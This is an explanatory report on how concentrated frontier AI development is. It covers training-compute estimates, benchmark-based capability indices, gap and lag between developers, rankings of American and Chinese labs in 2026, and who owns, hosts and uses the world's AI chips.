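# How concentrated frontier AI development is, and how fast its capabilities spread

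## What does "concentrated" mean here, and how is it measured?

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A handful of companies do this, nearly all of them American or Chinese. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached at a given date, and a *frontier developer* is an organisation that has recently trained such a model itself. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was a frontier model in 2023 but would be far below the frontier in December 2026.

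Concentration depends partly on how few organisations can reach the frontier, and partly on whether rivals take months or years to catch up. Both factors depend on how developers make frontier models.

### Making and running a large model

A model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers (its *parameters* or *weights*) that turn an input into an output. During *pretraining*, the developer feeds it text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words), has it predict the next token, and adjusts the weights after each error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In *post-training*, developers prepare the model for use by showing it worked examples or by rewarding its successful attempts at problems (reinforcement learning). *Inference*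 is running the finished model for users. It has become more expensive because newer "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

Leading companies publish little about this, so the fullest worked example comes from a smaller developer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates, documents six models along with their data, code and mishaps. The largest has about 375 billion parameters. It uses only 23.6 billion of them on any one token, because most layers contain 192 small "expert" networks and a router picks eight. Pretraining used 15.1 trillion tokens, and a "mid-training" stage added 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Post-training took 13.3 days. In that time the team trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, merged them into one model and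 tuned that model on demonstrations.

Training took so many chips partly because of memory. The model's weights fill 758 gigabytes and each of the team's Nvidia H200 chips holds 141, so storing one copy takes six chips, and training needs far more room for the extra numbers that determine how each weight changes. The chips must also exchange results constantly. The team split every layer across the eight chips of a single server, because only the links inside a server were fast enough for that traffic, and spread shares of the model over the rest of the cluster, which had to synchronise at each of 450,000 steps. The same chips scattered over unconnected buildings would have been far slower. The team also went back to a saved copy older than the latest one 40 times, mostly after the model's error had suddenly jumped.

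Once training ends, the developer decides who gets the weights. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight model*, while outsiders can use a *closed model* only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Publishing weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. Even then, not everyone has the hardware to run the model. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that is unrelated to K2-Horizon, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At K2-Horizon's two bytes per parameter, a single copy would take up 5.6 terabytes and need about 40 H200s, though compressed versions need fewer.

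### Counting compute

*Compute* means computing capacity, or the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. The unit for training compute is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects much of the public data on AI models, gives the usual shortcut for estimating it in its guide *Estimation*: count six operations per active parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. For K2-Horizon's pretraining, that is 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

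The number is easier to picture as time on chips. Nvidia's H100, the standard reference chip, can do at most about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and large training runs typically get 30–50% of that. At 40%, K2-Horizon's pretraining would take a single H100 roughly 170 years, or 2,000 of them about a month. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, over 200 times as much. That would take roughly 160,000 H100s three months.

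These totals are less certain than their notation suggests. When a developer publishes neither the model's size nor its hardware, Epoch has to estimate compute from press reports or even infer it from test scores. Its 90% range is a factor of three either way for the best estimates, ten for the middle grade and 31 for the most speculative, including the one for GPT-4. Better disclosure would not require much detail. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about pretraining, calls for reporting training compute to only one significant figure.

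Training compute also leaves out much of what a developer spends. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines it as the compute used to train the final version of a model, which excludes experiments and abandoned attempts. Some well-known cost estimates omit similar spending. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites an estimate of $5.576 million, excluding all prior research, for the base model behind R1, a Chinese reasoning model that startled investors in January 2025.

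The common unit for stocks of chips is the *H100-equivalent*. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. The peak for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit compares only peak speed, so it leaves out memory and the links between chips, which determined how the K2 Team laid out its whole run.

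### Owning, hosting, using and training

People who call AI concentrated may be referring to who owns the chips, where the chips are, who uses them, or who can build a frontier model with them. A firm or country can rank high on one of these and low on another.

Concentration can be measured by who owns AI chips, but the owners are not always the companies that train leading models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five *hyperscalers* (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, counting rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. Amazon's and Microsoft's own AI labs appear much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. As of early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic trained leading models on chips owned mostly by other companies: Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google for Anthropic.

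Chip location is a different measure again. American hyperscalers often build abroad, and Chinese companies can rent capacity outside China. A country may therefore host many chips while foreign owners decide what runs on them. Its government has some leverage over the data centers, for instance through permits and power supply, but may have no frontier model of its own. Epoch estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, but this figure counts chips by location and doesn't directly show whose models they train.

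Use is the hardest of these to observe, because neither chip sellers' accounts nor customs records show what a data centre is doing. Epoch AI began publishing estimates for five leading developers only in September 2026, with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It had earlier put OpenAI's share at 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the top five developers' combined share at probably under half. Much of the rest is used to serve other cloud customers or to select posts and advertisements for Google and Meta. The chips are therefore more concentrated by owner than by frontier developer, and many of them could in principle be transferred or put to other uses.

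Concentration can also refer to the ability to train a frontier model. This sense matters most here, and chip counts reveal the least about it. A crude test is to count the models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. But such a count covers only announced models whose compute outsiders can estimate. A large training run also shows only that someone could pay for it, so judging the model's quality requires testing it.

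### Putting different tests on one scale

Researchers test models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score from 0 to 100%. A single benchmark is a poor way to compare models over time, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. It separates models only during the short period when their scores fall in between. Researchers have also tested different models on different benchmarks.

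*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems using a method borrowed from school examinations. If one pupil sits an easy exam and a medium one, and another sits the medium exam and a hard one, their scores on the medium exam show who did better on the same test. That comparison makes it possible to estimate how much harder the hard exam is than the easy one. With enough overlaps, a statistical fit can place every pupil and every exam, or every model and every benchmark, on one scale. The paper's data included 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

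The method underlies the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which drew on 41 benchmarks by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the score climbs around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. This is one reason press reports of a model "doubling" a score mean little by themselves.

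The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scaled all other scores relative to those two points. A ten-point rise should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but a score of 150 is not twice as good as 75. Existing scores can change slightly because Epoch refits the whole data set when it adds new results.

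Capability isn't one number, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended the other way. Still, the single number predicted fairly well how long a task a model could complete, measured in human working time. Its R² was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. Two of the paper's five authors work at Google DeepMind, which funded the paper and whose models the index ranks, though Epoch runs the ECI independently.

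A bias that matters more here comes from developers tuning their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind open models are.

### Gap and lag

There are two ways to state a distance between developers on such a scale. Here are two invented ones, Alder and Birch:

| Best score | January | July | Next January |
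| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | 100 | 107 | 114 |
| Birch | 93 | 100 | 107 |

The *capability gap* is the vertical distance, the difference in score at the same date, which is seven points throughout. The *lag* is the horizontal distance, the time the follower takes to reach a score after the leader does. Alder reached 107 in July and Birch reached it the next January, so the lag is six months.

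How a gap in points converts to a lag in months depends on how fast the leader is improving. Alder gains 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI found for the ECI frontier after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The pace for older, non-reasoning models was six points a year, which would make a seven-point gap a lag of 14 months. When the leader speeds up, a follower can therefore stay the same number of points behind while its lag shrinks by more than half, or keep the same lag while the gap widens. One analyst may report that the follower is catching up and another that it is falling behind, and both may be reading the data correctly.

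The gap matters to a customer choosing a model today, while someone who wants to know how soon a dangerous ability will be available to everyone needs the lag. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking skills matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Such a figure measures how long catching up took in the past, while any estimate of how long it will take to match today's leader is a forecast.

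Lags are also less exact than they look. The ECI's 90% range for a recent leading model extends about three points either side of its score. At a rate of 14 points a year, three points is about eleven weeks, so published lags of five and seven months could easily reflect the same true lag.

### What the scores leave out

Unreleased models can distort the measured lag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about the models that companies use only internally, and the indices date a model from its release. Published lags are therefore too short whenever leaders hold models back for longer than followers do. Suppose Alder had its 107-point model working in March but held it back until July, while Birch released its own as soon as it worked. The real lag would be ten months instead of six.

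Short tests can also hide differences in reliability on long tasks. If two models complete 99% and 98% of individual steps correctly, they would score almost the same on a test of single steps. But on a 100-step job where any error is fatal, the better one would finish 37% of the time and the other 13%. Real jobs are more forgiving because models can notice and fix some mistakes. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which scores before release do not reliably predict usefulness in practice. Epoch AI now separately tests the top models on its own staff's work, and it reported a round of results in *Our latest work* from November 2026.

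Finally, capability scores don't measure how much a model costs to use. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both came close to the frontier of their time on popular benchmarks, but according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, only R1 was a cheap substitute for the leading models. K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and running one standard set of tests on it cost $2,437. A country or company that can download such a model for free may still be unable to afford to run it at scale, and a developer that has matched the leader's score may lack the chips to serve the leader's customers.

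## How many companies and countries can train a frontier model today?

In early December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, led the main rankings of general AI capability. Whether any others are at the frontier depends on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count. At the start of September, two companies were within three months of the leader, six within six months and ten within a year. All ten were American or Chinese.

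### Counting by distance from the leader

Those counts come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the gap between each developer's best model and the leader's converted into months at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026 give this order:

| Developer | Country | Best model (2026 release) | ECI | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 (June) | 162.5 | 0 |
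| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 (July) | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.7 Flash (August) | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max (August) | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.6 (August) | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Pro 0813 (August) | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.2 (August) | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 (June) | 152.0 | 9.0 |
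| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling-Small (July) | 150.2 | 10.6 |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M3 (June) | 147.8 | 12.6 |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3 Ultra (June) | 143.1 | 16.6 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 (April) | 142.5 | 17.1 |

No cut-off is obviously right. DeepSeek and Meta miss the six-month cut-off by about a week, but their scores are uncertain by around two points either way, which is equivalent to seven weeks. "Six to eight companies" is therefore a fairer count than "six". A third country qualifies only if the cut-off is extended to about a year and a half, which adds Mistral, the strongest developer on the list from outside the United States and China. Its best model scored about the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024.

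The September data include no model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Epoch AI scores a model only when it has results from at least four benchmarks, so ByteDance's absence doesn't mean that its models are weak.

Google ranked fourth, although it has held the record. Its best model at the time came from Flash, its line of smaller, faster models, and its most recent large model dated from February. For part of the summer, a strict ranking would have put Moonshot third in the world.

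### What changed in the autumn

Google publicly released its next large model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 13 October. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, it scored 166, against 169 for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three points is equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, so three companies were then within three months of the lead.

Then, on 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174, a record. The release moved Gemini 4 Argon from under three months behind to almost seven. Any count of frontier developers that uses a cut-off in months will drop when a leader releases a model and recover as the others release theirs. OpenAI followed within days with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong (2026),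 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts both models at the top of the index.

The most recent scores for the other developers come from a rival index, in which Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines nine evaluations into one number. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), an article by a Chinese AI entrepreneur, gives early December scores of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 62 each for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The best Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, in twelfth place with 47 points. Two days later, *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, gave the same score and place to a different model, MiniMax-M4, and 42 points to Z.ai's GLM-5.4. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places, so xAI and Meta were also outside the top ten.

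On this index, the frontier in December had three members, with a large gap below them. Some of the gap comes from a change in the tests. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, and 祁 points out that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the previous version. The new version gives 55% of the weight to complex tasks that a model carries out as an agent, and 60% to questions that aren't public. 祁 thinks the revision is reasonable because long autonomous work now matters most. Developers also have a harder time tuning their models to unpublished questions, which is a good reason to give the new ranking more weight than the old one.

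But that is only one ranking. On another leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash from October scored 1746 and one setting of Fable 5.2 scored 1753, each with a margin of error of more than 20 points. The order at the top also varies. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, although they thought it poor at software engineering.

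### Who has held the record

Every model to set the record on Epoch's index since GPT-4 in March 2023 came from an American company, and this was still true after Fable 5.2. By 1 September 2026 the record had passed through 18 models: 13 from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took the lead with 166, as Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported. (Epoch later revised that score to the 169 given above.)

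Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists its Gemini 3 Pro under the United Kingdom. Another Epoch AI data set lists the model under the United States. The American label seems better here, since Google owns the laboratory and supplies its chips and money.

Other developers have come close to the record. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.6 points below it, well within the margin of error. An Alibaba model came within 2.7 points the same month, the closest any Chinese developer had come by September 2026. Leads have also become short. GPT-4 stayed first for about a year, but the next longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

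### Counting by training compute

A second way to count is by training compute. Epoch AI has estimates for a recent model from each of seven leading developers: Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP), OpenAI's GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.3 × 10^25), Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10^25), DeepSeek V4 Pro (9.7 × 10^24), Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24) and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 (4.4 × 10^24). Adding K2-Horizon from the United Arab Emirates, at about 2 × 10^24, makes eight models:

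| Threshold | American | Chinese | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 | 4 | 1 |

This is only a sample, and the estimates are very rough. The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 3% below the 10^25 line, but estimates of its grade can typically be off by a factor of ten either way, so anywhere from none to all four of the Chinese models could be above the line. Google is missing because Epoch has no estimates for its recent Gemini models. Epoch also has none for the leading 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so this test is not much use for identifying today's frontier developers.

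Compute also predicts a model's quality only loosely. On these figures, Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out nine months after Grok 4, used about a fiftieth of its compute and scored two points higher.

Counts that use lower compute thresholds mostly measure who is taking part in AI development, not who can train a frontier model. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* counts models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Training a model at that threshold costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which many universities and start-ups could afford.

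### Counting notable models

The most widely quoted national totals come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey. It counts 50 notable American models in 2025, 30 Chinese and five South Korean, with one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Companies alone produced 87 of the year's 95 notable models (91.6%), academia alone produced one, and companies and academia produced five together. Tsinghua University is credited with four models, so most of those must have been joint work.

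By organisation, OpenAI had 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven and xAI five. DeepSeek and South Korea's LG AI Research had four each, and Meta, Moonshot, Z.ai and ByteDance had three each.

"Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff hand-pick models that advanced the state of the art, are historically significant or are widely cited. A model counts for a country if at least one author works at an institution there, so some models count for more than one country. Frequent releases also raise a developer's total. Alibaba had four more notable models than Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic's best model of the year scored about five points higher on Epoch's index than Alibaba's best.

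The 50 to 30 ratio is therefore weak evidence of who is ahead. The figures are better evidence that universities have almost stopped making leading models on their own, and that very few notable models come from outside the United States and China.

### Is China's wider field an advantage?

China has more companies close together, and they often overtake each other. Between late July 2025 and mid-July 2026, the top Chinese spot on Epoch's index changed hands ten times among Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, sometimes with a margin of less than a point. The overall record changed hands three times in the same period. By December, MiniMax, the lowest of the five Chinese companies in the September table, was level with Moonshot on Artificial Analysis's index.

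*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) argues that having many AI developers is in some ways a strength for China. The country stays near the frontier even if one or two companies fail. Rivals find it harder to predict where the next strong model will come from. For example, the food-delivery company Meituan entered only in June 2026, with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Different companies can also lead in different areas, as ByteDance has done in video generation. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, likewise credits a growing number of developers with matching DeepSeek's advances.

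Gul writes that "dozens" of companies produce competitive models, but that is too many if "competitive" means near the frontier. Four Chinese developers were within a year of the leader in Epoch's September scores, and Stanford HAI's 2025 list of notable models includes eight Chinese companies. Gul also cites the phone maker Xiaomi, which accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within a year of its first release. But that figure measures popularity, and customers there may choose a model because it is cheap. Chinese models aren't always cheaper. 虎嗅网 reports that GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, against $1.01 for OpenAI's higher-scoring GPT-6.2 Sol.

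The point about resilience is better supported. Without China's two best companies in the September table, its top score would have dropped from 157.3 to 155.2, a loss of less than two months of progress. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the American top score would have dropped by 5.4 points, or four and a half months. (In October, after Gemini 4 Argon, it would have dropped by three points.) These comparisons assume that companies fail separately, but a chip shortage or stricter limits on learning from American models would hit most Chinese companies at once.

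Having many developers may make it harder for a country to reach the frontier. China has far fewer chips than the United States and divides them among more developers. One estimate in 虎嗅网 is that a leading American company has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times as many as DeepSeek, which would therefore have at most 50,000. Ten companies with 50,000 chips each can try ten approaches, but none can do a training run that needs 500,000. Many Chinese developers publish their weights and methods, which saves some duplicated work but doesn't make any developer's cluster larger.

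The record so far fits that account. When Alibaba took the Chinese lead in July 2025, it was 2.7 points behind the world's best model. When Moonshot took it a year later, it was 5.2 points behind. Chinese companies overtaking one another kept the country close to the frontier but didn't narrow the gap. This record doesn't show what a more concentrated Chinese industry would have achieved with the same chips.

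### Who has joined and who has dropped out

At the end of 2023, the developers closest to GPT-4 on Epoch's index were Anthropic, Mistral, the Chinese start-up 01.AI and Google, in that order. Google and Anthropic later set record scores. Mistral came within 2.5 points of the record in July 2024 but was 20 points behind by September 2026. Its Medium 3.5, from April 2026, scored about seven points more than Medium 3 had almost a year earlier, half the frontier's rate of improvement.

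Epoch AI's September data include no models from 01.AI later than March 2024, from the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute later than May 2024, or from China's Baichuan later than September 2023. These developers are no longer competing to build the most capable general model, but they may well still be making models, and Gul lists Baichuan among those that are.

Several newcomers took their places. DeepSeek's first model on the index, a small coding model from November 2023, scored 31 points below GPT-4. Fourteen months later, its R1 was three points below the record. xAI's first model on the index is from December 2024, and seven months later the company almost tied for the lead. Thinking Machines is an American start-up founded in 2025. Its first models on the index, from July 2026, were less than a year behind the leader.

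Meta has dropped out of the frontier group and returned. Its Llama 3.1 was one point below the record in July 2024, but Llama 4 was more than 11 points behind the following April. Meta then rebuilt its AI group, and a year later its Muse Spark was six points behind. Being an established developer evidently doesn't keep a company at the frontier for long. According to Stanford HAI, Meta has made 86 notable models since 2014, more than any developer except Google, but only three of them date from 2025.

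The group of developers within a year of the frontier is fairly open, and well-funded or unusually efficient newcomers have been able to join it in under two years. The group that sets records is much more closed, and the last company to join it was Google, an established developer, in March 2025. Developers have to keep releasing new models to stay in either group, because at the recent pace a leader that released nothing new would be a year behind after twelve months.

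## Who owns the world's AI compute, and who uses it?

The hyperscalers own most of the world's AI chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. The five American labs with the most compute used between a third and a half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Published figures for China's share range from 5% to 15%, mainly because some include smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

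### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total of roughly 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of Google's compute came from TPUs, the chips it designs for itself. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and all Chinese companies together owned about a million, just over 5% of the world total.

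Nobody keeps a register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many have been sold from the chipmakers' revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch divides that revenue among Nvidia's chips, mostly using the company's comments to investors, and then divides each part by the chip's estimated price. If Nvidia earned $15 billion in a quarter from a chip that cost $30,000, for example, it must have sold half a million of them. The estimates can be checked against Nvidia's own statements that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation.

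Matching chips to owners is harder. Epoch uses company disclosures where they exist and fills the gaps with analysts' estimates and press reports. It runs a simulation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain numbers, and publishes the middle result with a 90% range. For Google's TPUs, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, the Nvidia figures are the most reliable and the figures for Amazon's Trainium chip are the least reliable. The rise in the hyperscalers' share is less certain than the 71% figure, because Epoch has little evidence on who bought Nvidia's chips before 2024.

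The method has several limitations. Epoch AI counts a chip once its maker books the revenue, often on delivery to a company that assembles servers, so the chip may not be in use until weeks or months later. About a quarter of the compute belongs neither to the hyperscalers nor to Chinese companies, and Epoch cannot name the owners of much of it. The world total includes smuggled chips, since somebody paid Nvidia for them, but they are listed under the wrong owner. The data also list chips by company and don't show which country the chips are in.

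### Where the chips are

Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so was in the rest of the world. The US share is close to the hyperscalers' 71% only by coincidence.

Customs records can reveal shipments that are missing from chipmakers' accounts. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap fits smuggling in which goods are falsely described when they leave Malaysia but correctly described when they reach China. Goods falsely described in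 both countries would not appear in either figure, so a customs-based figure for China could still be too low.

A country's share also doesn't show how many of its chips can work together on one training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

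### How much compute each lab uses

Epoch AI published these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Lab | Million H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figure for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
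| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Known data centres |

The figures cover chips available for research, training and serving users. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users, so it had far less than 1.74 million H100-equivalents for developing new models.

#### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert those figures into a number of chips.

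The first problem is whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch thinks it is 90% likely to cover the computing equipment alone. After small adjustments for rounding and possible error, Epoch uses 1.95 gigawatts.

The next step is to estimate how much power each chip needs. An H100, along with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,453 watts. A GB200, from the Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but can do 2.53 times as many operations. OpenAI doesn't publish its mix of chips, so Epoch assumes it resembles what Nvidia was selling at the time, with a delay for installation. That gives about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip. The rest is arithmetic:

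- Power for 1.48 Hoppers and one Blackwell: 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 ≈ 4,240 watts
- Their computing capacity: 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100-equivalents
- Capacity per megawatt: 4.01 ÷ 0.00424 ≈ 945 H100-equivalents
- OpenAI's total: 1,950 × 945 ≈ 1.84 million

Epoch's full model gives 1.74 million. That is a little lower at least partly because the model includes some older A100 chips, which do less computing per watt.

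Epoch also made an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 and the going hourly price of renting a chip. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. The largest remaining risk to the 2025 estimate is that the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling, in which case OpenAI had only a little over a million H100-equivalents, about as many as Meta's lab.

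#### The other four labs

Epoch bases its figure for Anthropic on a guess by a rival, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that about half of this powered Trainium chips, which are less efficient than Blackwells, and arrives at 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's reported spending suggests a smaller fleet. It paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI paid, although 1.4 gigawatts is 74% of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have spent less because it added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip. The fleet can't have been very small, because Epoch estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100-equivalents.

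Google DeepMind's compute is the hardest to estimate. Google owned 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, but part of that half serves DeepMind's Gemini models to companies. Epoch guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, which is 1.58 million H100-equivalents. DeepMind's share could plausibly range from a third to two-thirds, so nobody outside Google can tell whether it had more compute than OpenAI.

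Similarly, about 1.7 million of Meta's H100-equivalents were running, and Epoch assigns about half of them to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta may also have rented about 90,000 more.

The estimate for xAI, which SpaceX has since bought and which Epoch now calls SpaceXAI, is the most certain. Its two data centres in Memphis held about 554,000 H100-equivalents, and it had perhaps 60,000 elsewhere. (Epoch's documentation gives a total of 635,000, because it allows for the chance that another part of Colossus 2 was already running.)

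#### Did the five labs use less than half?

The five estimates total 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The labs' share depends on how many of the world's chips were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running, and the five labs had 38% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running, and the labs had just over half.

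But a six-month delay would also mean that Google and Meta had fewer chips running. At the low end of Epoch's range for each company, the five labs' total falls to about 5.6 million, or 47% of the 12 million. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that the estimate for OpenAI probably leaves out. Counting them might raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter and the combined share to about 51%. The five labs therefore probably used less than half, and about 40% is a better guess than 50%.

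Other customers used the rest. They include Google's and Meta's other businesses, smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and the AI labs at Microsoft and Amazon. Chinese developers are also in this group, because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American labs so far. OpenAI's compute was growing faster than the world's in 2025, and Anthropic's probably was too, so the five labs' share has probably risen since then.

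### How a lab can lead without owning chips

Leasing chips secures them for a developer's work as well as owning them does. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, and one research firm describes five-year terms as typical. During the contract, OpenAI decides how to use the chips, while its cloud providers have to fund their purchase.

A company's AI lab doesn't necessarily get to use all the chips the company owns. Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI rented, but DeepMind probably had slightly less than OpenAI. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, which competes with DeepMind.

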